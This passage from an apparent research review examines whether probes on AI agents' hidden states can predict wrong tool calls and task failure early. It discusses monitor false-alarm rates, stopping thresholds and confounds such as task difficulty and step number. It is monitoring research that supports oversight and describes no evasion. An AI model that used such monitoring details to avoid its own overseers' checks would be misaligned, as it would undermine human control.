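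All four studies use errors that the models made themselves. Healy and colleagues report that they removed the reference call from the conversation and had the model write a new one, although Ke and colleagues say the labels in that study came from deliberately corrupted calls. The difference matters because a corrupted call contains text the model might never have written, and a probe could learn to detect the unfamiliar text instead of the mistake.

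### Predicting whether the agent will call a tool

Ke and colleagues obtained much higher AUROCs with predictions made before the agent had written anything. Across the six models, the AUROCs ranged from 0.908 to 0.996 for unnecessary calls and from 0.895 to 1.000 for missing calls. Of the results in the field, these look most like true anticipation.

These AUROCs depend on how the prompts were labelled. Ke and colleagues had each model attempt every prompt eight times and kept a prompt only if all eight attempts made the error or none did. For Qwen3-4B, this removed 22 of the 177 prompts in the test set for unnecessary calls. The excluded prompts are those where the model makes the error in some attempts but not others. A probe on the prompt gives all eight attempts the same score, so the AUROC measures only how well the probe recognises prompts that reliably lead to an error, as the paper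 explains.

The unnecessary calls also came mostly from prompts that listed no tool. Half of the prompts were of this kind, and the other half listed one unsuitable tool. In a later test, Qwen3-4B made a call in 53% of the cases with no tool and in only 1% of those with an unsuitable one. A rule that checked only whether the prompt listed a tool would have had an AUROC of about 0.83 on these outcomes. The probe does better, but much of the task is recognising an empty tool list.

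Detecting a wrong tool call took surprisingly few features. Each layer contains a block of units called neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Ke and colleagues found that one or two neurons were enough to detect missing calls and 2 to 16 were enough to detect unnecessary ones, while invalid arguments took about 128. The detectors they used were larger, and the one for invalid arguments in Qwen3-4B gave weight to 330 neurons.

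Ke and colleagues detected the errors almost as well with random neurons, drawing the same number from each layer as in the selected set. The small number of selected neurons therefore doesn't show that the model has a few special neurons for tool errors. With 45 neurons in Qwen3-4B, the AUROC for unnecessary calls was 0.996 for the selected neurons and 0.989 on average for random ones. The signal is apparently so widespread that almost any small sample contains it. For invalid arguments, 41 selected neurons gave 0.780 and 41 random ones 0.748, which suggests a weaker signal that a detector has to collect from more of the model.

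When a model reasons in writing before it acts, its hidden state at the end of the prompt may come too early to predict errors well. Ke and colleagues compared that state with the one at the last token of the reasoning. The later state predicted missing calls better in all four Qwen3 models, with the AUROC for Qwen3-4B rising from 0.970 to 0.991. For unnecessary calls, the AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.789 for Qwen3-4B but fell from 0.927 to 0.743 for Qwen3-8B, although average precision, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring cases, improved in both. The figures for unnecessary calls are probably based on very few errors, since Qwen3-4B made such calls in less than 1% of cases when it reasoned first.

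Tatsat and Shater replayed steps from Nemotron, a dataset of recorded agent runs, and treated the next recorded action as the correct decision. Their tool-need probe therefore learns what the recorded agent should do, not whether the model whose hidden states it reads (GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B) will make a mistake. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a model's need for a tool can often be read from its hidden states even when the model does not act on it.

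Tatsat and Shater's probe works on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. People can often describe in words what the nonzero features respond to. The strongest features for tool need in GPT-OSS included ones for numbers, measurements and mathematical expressions, which suggests that the probe partly recognises questions about data and calculation. Sparse features make a warning easier to inspect but lower the probe's accuracy. It was right on 75.3% of the steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, compared with 81.8% and 81.0% when it used the raw hidden states. About half of the steps required a tool, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

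When GPT-OSS made its own decisions on held-out steps, it omitted 34% of the required tool calls. The probe had flagged about 258 of these 343 steps (75%) as requiring a tool. This is about the same as its rate for all steps that required a tool in the main test, which was 74%. The probe predicts the need for a tool, so a monitor can detect an omission only by comparing that prediction with what the agent does. The probe also wrongly flagged 23% of the steps that required no tool.

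Tatsat and Shater's second probe classifies the next tool action as low, medium or high risk. Its accuracy for GPT-OSS was 90.3%, but 89% of the actions were low-risk, so always predicting low risk would have been nearly as accurate. The probe correctly classified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with raw hidden states.

### Errors a simpler check would catch

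A program can catch many faulty calls without a probe by comparing each call with the tool's definition and rejecting it if it has a syntax error, an unknown name, a missing required argument or a value of the wrong type. These kinds make up nearly half of Llama-3.3-70B's errors in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. The rest are mainly wrong values of the right type, with a few unnecessary calls. The probe's main AUROC counts all these errors together, so it does not show how much the probe would add to a system that already checks the format. The paper does report that probes trained on some error types also detect others.

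A checker with access to the environment can do more. *StateMirror* (2026) describes one for coding agents that extracts the assumptions behind a proposed action, such as that a file exists, and tests them before the action runs. More than 85% of the confirmed faulty calls in its data rested on assumptions about the file system or names defined in Python, which a program can check directly without estimating a probability.

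The risk probe also has a simpler alternative. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels from keywords in the tools' names, so the probe is useful only before the agent has written the name. After that, a lookup table gives the label with certainty.

No check of this kind would catch `months=5`. The tool and the parameter both exist, and 5 is a valid number of months. Ke and colleagues' results on invalid arguments are therefore the best evidence that hidden states can add something to ordinary checks, because all the calls they scored could be parsed and used a suitable tool.

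### False alarms when errors are rare

An agent in regular use may make far fewer errors than the models in these tests, in which case most alarms from even a good detector would be false. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, probes on the later layers that were set to catch 90% of wrong calls also flagged, on average, about 34% of correct calls for the 70-billion-parameter models and between 50% and 60% for the smaller ones.

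Suppose an agent based on one of the larger models makes 1,000 calls, of which 20 are wrong. The probe catches 18 of them but also flags 34% of the 980 correct calls, or about 333, so only about 5% of its 351 alarms are right. If the agent asks the user to confirm every flagged call, the user answers about 20 questions for each error caught. If 100 of the 1,000 calls were wrong, which is close to the error rate in the test, the same probe would catch 90 and raise 306 false alarms, so about 23% of its alarms would be right. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common errors are.

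A stricter threshold reduces interruptions but misses more errors. For GPT-OSS-20B, Healy and colleagues' classifier caught 53% of the wrong calls and flagged only about 3% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would catch about 11 of the 20 errors and raise about 27 false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed error does. Nine missed errors may be acceptable in a loan calculator that the user can correct, but not in an agent that sends payments.

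Subramani and colleagues turn this trade-off into a rule. If a correct call is worth 1, holding a call back is worth 0 and executing a wrong call costs c, the system should execute a call only when its probability of being correct is greater than

c / (1 + c)

If a wrong call costs nine times what a correct one gains, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equal, it is 0.5.

The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, and calibration depends on the error rate. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on data in which 10% of the calls are wrong, and it gives a call a 50% chance of being wrong. If only 2% of the calls are wrong in use and nothing else changes, a call with that score has only about a 16% chance of being wrong. A developer who keeps the old probabilities will block many calls that the rule would allow with corrected probabilities.

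## Predicting the failure of a whole task from its first steps

An agent can fail a task without making a malformed tool call, as in the boots run. To prevent such failures, a monitor has to predict the outcome of the whole run, preferably before most of the work is done. Ruan and colleagues tested whether a monitor can do this from hidden states within the first six steps.

### One probe per step

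The agents worked in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, an agent has to make a target item by working through crafting recipes with several stages. In WebShop, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, an agent can only enter a search or click on something visible on the page. Three small models served as agents: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each attempted 100 TextCraft tasks eight times and 200 WebShop tasks four times, which gave 800 runs per model in each environment. A run could last up to 20 steps in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop.

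Each of the six probes uses a single vector, taken from the last token of the action at its step. No probe receives the scores of earlier probes, so any information it uses from earlier steps must be in that vector.

Ruan and colleagues trained the probe for each step only on runs that were still going at that step. This matches live use, because a run that ended at step 2 never reaches the step-4 probe. It also leaves less training data for the later probes, especially in TextCraft, where many runs end early.

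### Early signals in TextCraft, later ones in WebShop

In TextCraft, the step-1 probes had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 at step 1 to 0.896 at step 3, and later to above 0.92. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the AUROC was near chance at first, and the probes became informative only after step 2. The paper's abstract describes failure as predictable from the first round of interaction, which fits the two TextCraft results but hardly fits the WebShop ones.

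The gap has a large effect on how many failing runs a developer would catch. Suppose the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets a threshold that 95% of the successful runs stay below. The share of failing runs above the threshold would be about 9% with an AUROC of 0.591, about 45% with 0.86, and about 55% with 0.896.

Ruan and colleagues did not test why the timing differs, but differences between the environments may explain it. A WebShop agent writes its first search before seeing any products and makes many of the decisive choices later, such as which product to open and which options to select. In TextCraft, the number of recipes an item requires is fixed throughout the run, so a long chain of recipes may make failure likely from the start, and the hidden state could reflect that as early as step 1.

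The increase in WebShop is more interesting than the high values in TextCraft. The shopper's request is the same at step 3 as at step 1, so most of the added information probably came from the agent's actions and the shop's responses. Runs ending before step 3 can hardly explain the increase, because buying anything takes at least a search, a click on a product and a click on the buy button. The new information might be specific to the run, such as a search that left out "hiking". It might also be about the task, since poor search results could mean that the shop has few suitable products, which would affect other runs of the task too.

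Given the three-click minimum, the third action in the shortest runs is the purchase itself. If the AUROC at step 3 includes those runs, it partly measures how well the probe predicts the outcome of purchases the agent has already chosen, when stopping would no longer save any steps. TextCraft runs often end sooner, so the AUROC at step 2 may have the same problem there.

A WebShop run succeeds only if the agent understands the request and writes its actions in the required format, and either requirement could explain the weak early result for Llama-3.2-3B. Ruan and colleagues gave Llama a stricter instruction to reduce invalid actions, and they acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two requirements. Choosing the best of seven layers may have raised the results for Qwen3-1.7B slightly, but it could not by itself lift an AUROC from chance to 0.9.

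A further test used 120 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, with 20 tasks from each of six families. The AUROC was 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B, which succeeded in 250 of its 477 runs, and 0.764 for the less successful Qwen3-1.7B. The paper gives one value per model and does not specify the step at which it was measured. The researchers excluded Llama-3.2-3B because it succeeded too rarely, solving only 10 of 68 tasks even in a pilot with a more favourable selection. They trained new probes for ALFWorld, so the result shows that the method works in a third environment, though probably later than step 1 in some cases, as in WebShop.

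### What cheap surface features miss

Hidden states are harder to obtain than an agent's visible behaviour, so a probe has to predict better than features an outsider could measure. Ruan and colleagues compared their probes with a logistic regression on five surface features:

- the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action
- the same average over all earlier steps
- the number of tokens generated
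- the length of the text so far
- the number of earlier steps in which the environment's response contained a word such as "error", "invalid" or "fail"

They report that this surface model was barely better than chance after the first step and became informative only around the third or fourth. Part of the delay comes from the choice of features. Two of the five depend on earlier steps, so at step 1 the model has only the probability and length of the first action and the length of the prompt.

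The features also detect some failures better than others. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) describes WebShop runs in which the agent had to buy yellow pillow covers for under 50 dollars. It clicked "Buy Now" on a read-only sub-page, received repeated messages that the action was invalid, and ran out of steps. A count of error messages would rise in these runs, unlike in the boots run, but only after the agent was already stuck.

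Ruan and colleagues compared the two kinds of input by putting each into the same stopping rule, designed to let 95% of the successful runs finish, and measuring how many generated tokens it saved. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe saved 41.6% and the surface features 9.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the figures were 42.2% and 24.8%. The surface features saved less in every comparison. Stopping a run at step 1 saves more tokens than stopping it at step 4, so the gap reflects both better ranking and earlier warning.

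The researchers then gave the probe the five surface features as extra inputs. The probe did no better in any of the six combinations, and they concluded that the hidden states already contain whatever the surface features measure. This is plausible, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could estimate a run's length almost perfectly from hidden states. But the lack of improvement is weak evidence for it, because a probe trained on only a few hundred runs may benefit little from five numbers added to a vector of several thousand.

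In the coding runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied with Laguna-XS.2, a baseline that used only text position and turn count had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's after one, three, five and ten turns. The advantage that Ruan and colleagues found may therefore not extend to other agents and tasks.

### Would a better reader of the text do as well?

None of the five surface features describes what the agent wrote. Someone who read the request and the first search in the boots run would notice that "hiking" was missing, and a language model could too. The hidden states predicted failure better than the five features, but Ruan and colleagues leave a comparison with a monitor that reads the text to future work.

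In principle, hidden states add no information beyond the text and the model's fixed weights, because the model computes them entirely from those two. But a probe takes almost no compute to run once the hidden states are available, so the practical question is how large and well trained a text-reading monitor would have to be to match it.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the text and outcomes of completed coding runs. At each check, the monitor receives the step count and the last three actions with their results. When it monitored runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, its AUROC at step 5 was 0.642 on one benchmark and 0.645 on another. The same base model without fine-tuning had 0.494 and 0.450. The text therefore contained an early signal, but the model needed training on thousands of tasks to use it.

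A much stronger model may need no such training. Liang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to judge the same excerpts from runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored 0.747, compared with 0.561 for their own monitor, on a version of AUROC that compares only moments at which the runs had cost about the same.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had less success with text in *Continue or Restart?*. Features of the first part of a coding run helped only modestly to rank runs of different tasks, and even a fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter language model did no better than chance at comparing runs of the same task.

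These monitors were tested on different tasks and with much stronger agents than the TextCraft and WebShop probes, so comparing the AUROCs does not show which method is better. A fair test would compare a trained text reader and a probe on the same runs at the same steps.

### Labelling each step by the agent's prospects

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) labelled individual steps more precisely than the final outcome allows in *From Actions to Understanding*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on expert demonstrations in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for simple science experiments. To label a step, they restarted the agent from that point several times, let it finish, and averaged the final rewards. If eight of ten continuations earned the full reward of 1 and the other two earned nothing, the step's label would be 0.8.

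They then turned these averages into the labels "success" and "failure" with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares each value with a set of reference cases. They set it to limit each kind of labelling error to 10%. A step that fits both groups or neither gets no label. With these labels, the search without "hiking" would count as a failure only if the agent rarely recovered from it.

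Kaur and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each step and layer. In ALFWorld, the probes classified 95% of the labelled cases correctly at step 2, 85% to 90% at step 3, and 60% to 90% from step 4 on. In ScienceWorld, they were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar kinds of tasks. Shifting the agent's hidden states in the "success" direction at step 3 in ScienceWorld raised the agent's accuracy by 1.1%, which the researchers call a preliminary result.

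The test sets were probably very small, which makes this evidence for early prediction weaker than it looks. Every reported accuracy in ALFWorld is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test cases per step. An accuracy of 95% would then mean 19 correct and 60% would mean 12, so much of the variation from step to step could be chance. Leaving out the unclear cases also makes the classification easier than it would be in live use, where a monitor has to score every run.

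The labels also limit the result, because they average over many continuations and do not depend on how the recorded run ended. At step 2, that average is likely to be close to the agent's usual success rate on the task, so a probe could do well by recognising which tasks are hard. Kaur and colleagues report no comparison with surface features or with a predictor that does not see the run. Their results suggest that hidden states reflect the agent's prospects early in a run, but the experiments do not test whether a probe can tell which of two runs of the same task will fail.

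### The comparison the repeated runs allowed

Ruan and colleagues could have answered that question without new runs. They had eight runs of every TextCraft task and four of every WebShop task, with an outcome and a failure score for each run. For tasks with both successful and failed runs, they could have checked whether the failed runs had higher failure scores.

The paper groups runs by task only to keep all runs of a task on the same side of each split. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a within-task AUROC or compares the probes with a predictor that ignores the run. A probe on the last token of the prompt would have been another simple check. If it had also reached 0.86, the agent's first action would have added nothing to the prediction.

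The published AUROCs cannot fill this gap. If every task has the same number of runs, then at step 1 at most one in 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run come from the same task in TextCraft, and one in 200 in WebShop, whatever the success rates. A TextCraft probe that ranked runs of the same task at random could still reach an AUROC of 0.995. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same coding task, and their early probes were close to chance. They contrast this result with the one reported by Ruan and colleagues.

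## Predicting dead ends while the work is under way

A run can reach a dead end many steps before it finishes. A coding agent may keep revising code that will never pass its tests, a household agent may lose track of its task and wander between rooms, and a research agent may settle on a wrong answer. A probe trained only on final outcomes cannot identify which of these problems has occurred, so some researchers have looked for the specific problem in the hidden states.

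### Code that fails its tests

Silva and colleagues tested how much a coding agent's hidden states reveal about the code it is working on. Their 22,714 runs came from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in several programming languages, and each run could last up to 100 steps. After every edit, the researchers saved the code and checked four properties:

- Well-formedness: the code parses or compiles.
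- Full correctness: the code passes the benchmark's tests for the task.
- Partial correctness: fewer tests fail than at the start of the run.
- Regression: at least one test that passed at the start now fails.

They trained a separate probe for each property at five depths of the model. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen3.6, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen3.6, Pro |
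|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Full correctness | 0.727 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.832 |
| Partial correctness | 0.708 | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.841 |
| Regression | 0.678 | 0.721 | 0.745 | 0.792 |

For the last three properties, the best layer was always 21 or 31 out of 40. Well-formedness behaved differently. On Verified, where more than 92% of its labels were positive, the probes were close to chance. On Pro, where only 52% to 57% were positive, the AUROC was much higher, but the first layer alone reached 0.760 for Laguna and 0.727 for Qwen3.6. The current token dominates the hidden state at that depth, and it may indicate the programming language but hardly whether a whole project compiles. The probe probably learned which languages tend to fail the check. For full correctness, the first layer reached only 0.587 and 0.664 on Pro, so that property depends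 less on such clues.

The probes can also use another shortcut, at the start of each run. Until the agent makes its first edit, every token has the label of the original code. That code fails the tests, because each task requires something that does not yet work, and by definition it has no regressions and no improvement over itself. All tokens before the first edit therefore have the same label for each of the last three properties, and a predictor does much better just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything.

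Suppose, using invented proportions, that 40% of the tokens come before the first edit and half of the remaining 60% belong to code that passes. All the passing tokens then come after an edit, and 40 of every 70 failing tokens come before one. A predictor that uses only whether an edit has happened would correctly rank 57% of the pairs of passing and failing tokens and tie on the other 43%, for an AUROC of about 0.79, which is close to the AUROCs in the table. Silva and colleagues don't report this baseline, although it could be computed from an ordinary log.

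### Predicting the code's state 25 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the label k steps later, with a separate probe for each distance up to 50 steps. They call the distance over which this works the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at about 25 steps. These are the approximate AUROCs for Laguna and full correctness at the best layer:

| Benchmark | Current step | 25 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead |
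|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The curve flattens at 25 steps, but the AUROC is still slightly above chance at 50 steps. On Verified, the signal at that point is too weak to be of much practical use, because the probe ranks only about 55% of pairs correctly. The signal is stronger on Pro.

The label at any step comes from the most recent edit, which the agent may have made long before the probe reads the hidden state. A correct prediction therefore may not concern a future edit, although the paper describes these results as predictions of edits the agent has not yet made. In an invented run of 52 steps, an edit at step 12 fails the tests and another at step 30 passes them, so the label is "fails" up to step 29 and "passes" from step 30 on. A probe that predicts five steps ahead can start from any of the first 47 steps,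 and the future label differs from the current one only when it starts from steps 25 to 29. Repeating the current label is correct for the other 42. At a distance of 20 steps, the label differs for 20 of the 32 possible starting steps, so repeating it works much less well.

Real runs have few edits too. The median run had 52 steps and two edits, and 38% of the runs had at most one edit. The long runs used to test these predictions probably had more edits.

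It is possible to calculate how well a probe would do if it detected only the current state of the code and anticipated nothing. Let A be its AUROC for the current label. Among the positions where the code passes k steps later, let a be the share where it already passes now, and let b be the same share among the positions where the code fails k steps later. If the score depends on nothing but the current label, the AUROC at distance k is

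0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a − b)

With A = 0.77, as on Verified, and with a = 0.25 and b = 0.05, this gives 0.554. That matches the result at 25 steps, so a modest amount of carry-over could explain it. On Pro, the difference between a and b would have to be about 0.47, which seems large, particularly since Laguna's median run there had four edits, each of which could change the label. Carry-over alone is a less convincing explanation on Pro.

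Step number may explain some of the rest. Silva and colleagues left out the last 50 steps of each run, so a run of 60 steps contributed only its first ten. An agent at step 40 is more likely to have working code 25 steps later than an agent at step 1, because it has had more time. Detecting the step number could therefore improve a probe's predictions.

The probe may also be recognising tasks that the model nearly always fails. On such a task, the code will fail now, 25 steps later and 50 steps later, so the probe would lose no accuracy as the distance grows. This fits the flat part of the curve better than planning does, because an agent's plans presumably become less reliable further ahead.

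None of the paper's controls (shuffled labels, a split by task and a repeat limited to 15 steps) separates these explanations. Shuffling the labels, for example, removes the effect of carry-over along with any real ability to predict later outcomes. A more direct test would compare runs whose code is failing at the same step, and check whether the probe can predict which of them will later have passing code. Ideally, all the runs would attempt the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found only a weak early signal when they compared runs on the same task.

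The results show that hidden states carry information about the current code, and that some of it remains useful many steps later. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the agent uses this information when it decides what to do.

### A household agent that loses its objective

In ALFWorld, the simulated household, an agent told to clean a mug and put it on a desk might find the mug, lose track of the task while looking for the sink, and spend the rest of the run opening cabinets. *Goal-Drift Probes*, a paper listed for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that linear probes predicted failure in ALFWorld three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the ReAct format, in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and receives the environment's response.

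This is far higher than the 0.815 that Ruan and colleagues measured in ALFWorld with a model of the same family and size. Their probes covered the first six steps of a run, whereas a probe that reads the hidden state three steps before a failure may be reading it very late in the run. How late depends on what counts as a failure, but the ICML listing gives only an abstract, which doesn't define failure or state the step limit.

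ALFWorld runs commonly fail by reaching the step limit. *RLAnything* (2026), for example, describes a failed run as one that did not finish the task within the maximum number of steps. If *Goal-Drift Probes* uses the same definition with a 50-step limit, its probe is applied to a failing run at step 47, three steps before the end. For a successful run that finishes at step 14, the same point would be step 11. A step counter could tell these two runs apart without hidden states. A warning at step 47 would also have little practical value, since stopping then would save only three steps.

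The researchers dealt with the step counter by removing step number from the hidden states. The abstract does not give the procedure, but the usual method fits a straight line to each number h in the hidden state as a function of the step t, and keeps only what the line does not explain:

r = h − (α + βt)

Here α and β are the intercept and slope of the fitted line. Over the data used for the fit, each remainder r is uncorrelated with t, and so is any weighted sum of the remainders. A linear probe's score is such a sum, so it can no longer rise or fall steadily with the step number. With the linear trend removed, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, so a steady drift of the hidden states over time cannot account for most of the result.

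Subtracting a linear trend over steps can leave other information about the step number in the hidden state. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 at steps 1 to 4 and 1 at step 5, the last step allowed. The best-fitting line is 0.2t − 0.4, and subtracting it leaves 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.4. These values no longer correlate with the step number, but the highest is still at step 5, so a probe could recognise the last step. Comparing failed and successful runs only at the same step would avoid this problem.

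Even if step number were removed perfectly, the signs of a stuck agent would remain. *ARLArena* (2026) found that successful ALFWorld runs more often move on from exploring to handling objects, while failed runs often keep navigating and handle fewer objects. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) tested a language model that reads the agent's text and predicts failure early. The model's prompt lists loops and repeated failed actions among the clear signs. Three steps before the limit, anyone reading the log would see these signs in many failing runs. The abstract of *Goal-Drift Probes* reports that the probe did far better than a behavioural baseline, but not which behaviours the baseline used.

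In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi ask when a probe supports a claim about an action still to come and when it only describes the prompt or the run so far. They studied harmful actions, but the question also applies to predicting dead ends. If the agent has three steps left and still has to find the sink, clean the mug and carry it to the desk, the run will fail almost regardless of what it does next. A probe could predict that failure correctly without detecting anything about the agent's next action.

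The link to a lost objective is also uncertain. A second set of probes identified the agent's task from its hidden states with 83.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each task class), so the objective is usually present in the hidden states. To show that failing agents lose it, the researchers would have to find that the task becomes harder to identify as a run approaches failure, but the abstract reports no such comparison. An agent can also fail while remembering its objective, for example by searching the wrong rooms for the mug.

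The researchers compared different ways of failing. The directions in the hidden states for each failure mode had a cosine similarity of at least 0.79. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) They interpret this as a single "about-to-fail" direction. Some similarity would arise anyway if they computed each direction by subtracting the same average of successful runs from the average of one failure mode. If the averages for two failure modes and for successful runs were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A value of 0.79 is well above that, but all the failure modes could involve late steps and repeated failed actions, which could also make the directions similar.

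The result held up beyond a single set of runs. The AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the original model, it was about 0.99 on types of task left out of training. In two further collections of runs with new random seeds, it was 0.88 to 0.91. These lower values are probably a better guide to what a developer would see on new runs, and they suggest that the probe learned some features peculiar to the first collection.

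### Settling on an answer too early

Suppose an agent must find out where an opera's composer was born, and its first search returns a different composer with the same name. If it accepts the wrong composer, its answer will be wrong even if every later search is sensible. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta (2026) calls this premature commitment and looks for signs of it by comparing several runs of the same question.

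Unlike an ordinary probe, Mehta's method compares hidden states across repeated runs of the same question. Mehta had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often require facts from more than one document, and ran each question ten times. For each question, Mehta took the hidden state at the last token of a given step in every run and averaged the cosine similarity over all 45 pairs of runs. If the hidden states are similar even though the runs retrieved different documents, Mehta concludes that the agent has settled on one interpretation.

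Mehta then checked whether this similarity predicted how consistently the agent behaved, measured by how much the number of steps varied among the ten runs. At step 4, the correlation was −0.35, so the number of steps tended to vary less on questions with more similar hidden states. It varied about four times as much in the quarter of questions with the least similar states as in the quarter with the most similar. There was no such relation at steps 1 and 2. Controlling for accuracy and for whether the question was easy or hard strengthened the step 4 correlation to −0.45.

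The pattern also appeared in other models and on other questions, but not always at the same step, so a monitor that reads only one fixed step could easily miss the signal. Qwen-2.5-72B had a correlation of −0.65 at step 4, and the smaller Phi-3 had its strongest correlation, −0.58, at step 5. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that Llama answered in about five steps, the correlation was −0.83 at step 3 and had disappeared by step 4.

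The similarity did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On hard questions that Llama answered consistently but wrongly, the average similarity was 0.935, compared with 0.903 on hard questions it mostly got right. The difference could be due to chance, though Mehta points out that this does not prove the two groups are the same. So a high similarity may indicate that the agent has settled on a composer, but not whether he is the right one. Similarly, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a commitment signal in the hidden states matched the model's eventual answer before the model wrote it, even when that answer was wrong.

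Mehta also trained ordinary linear probes to predict whether each run would give the correct answer. Their AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.56, at best barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Llama got 64 of the 100 questions right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten. Only the other 13 had both outcomes, so the probes had little data for learning to distinguish a failing run from a successful run of the same question. A probe could still have scored well by recognising the hard questions, but 100 questions are few for learning that.

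The hidden states may be similar simply because the runs read the same documents. Mehta measured how many words the retrieved texts had in common, and this overlap predicted consistent behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After controlling for the overlap, the correlation for the hidden states was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Mehta accepts that similar inputs may explain much of the effect, and proposes replaying fixed documents while the reasoning varies. For now, developers might predict an agent's consistency as well by comparing its search results across runs as by comparing its hidden states.

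An experiment with prompts gives some evidence that more than the input is involved. At step 3, Mehta told the agent to commit to a strategy and follow it through. This reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with a neutral prompt of the same length, but by only 15% compared with no added prompt, and the 15% reduction was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The neutral prompt raised the similarity of the hidden states from 0.922 to 0.979, yet run length varied slightly more than with no added prompt. Shared text alone can therefore make hidden states similar, even if the agent has not committed to a strategy. Neither prompt changed accuracy significantly.

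Mehta also built a monitor that classifies questions as consistent or inconsistent from the hidden states at step 4. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 for Llama on an easier version of the task, which keeps only the most and least consistent fifths of the questions. When Mehta split all the questions at the median, the same features scored 0.73. The best of the five feature sets scored 0.85 on the median split, and the other three scored between 0.55 and 0.58.

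The monitor needs several runs of the same question, and with three runs its AUROC on the easier version was 0.81. It scores the question rather than each run, so it cannot identify which run is going wrong. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead follows a single decision through the agent's reasoning, in a grid world where the agent chooses which way to move. It checks the agent's preferred action at successive points to find where the preference stops changing. The preference changed six times on average before that point, which typically came around the middle of the reasoning. An observer can identify the point only in retrospect, because any preference might still change.

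If a monitor could identify the questions an agent has not settled, a developer could run the agent several more times on those and take the most common answer. Mehta tried this on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions on which a single run was right 59% of the time and a majority vote over several runs added 9 percentage points. Runs took 15 to 22 steps, and the similarity at step 4 did not predict where extra runs would help. The similarity at the final step did predict this, but the runs used to measure it are finished by then, so the signal can save only further runs.

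Giving more runs to the unsettled questions raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points over giving every question the same number. Mehta compared this with a rule that ignores hidden states and stops sampling once the answers agree. Using the hidden states gave better results with a budget of about two runs per question, but the simpler rule did at least as well with more than three.

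## How task difficulty can look like failure prediction

Studies of failure probes usually compute the AUROC over runs of many tasks, and an agent fails some tasks much more often than others. A predictor can therefore reach a high AUROC by giving higher failure scores to harder tasks, even if it has no information about the run it is scoring.

### Two tasks, ten runs each

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified that involve fixing Django, a Python framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor could give every run the failure rate of its task, which is 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973. Such a predictor is run-blind, because nothing the agent does during a run affects the score.

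Ten of the 20 runs failed and ten succeeded, so there are 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Scores | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9 against 0.1 | Correct |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.9 against 0.9 | Tie |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.1 against 0.1 | Tie |
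| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 against 0.9 | Wrong |

Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

If a developer stopped every run with a score above 0.5, the rule would stop nine of the ten failing runs and only one of the ten successful ones. It would do this by stopping every run of django-10973 and no runs of django-10914. The developer could have made the same decision before starting the agent, and under this rule the agent would never solve django-10973.

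### Splitting the AUROC into two parts

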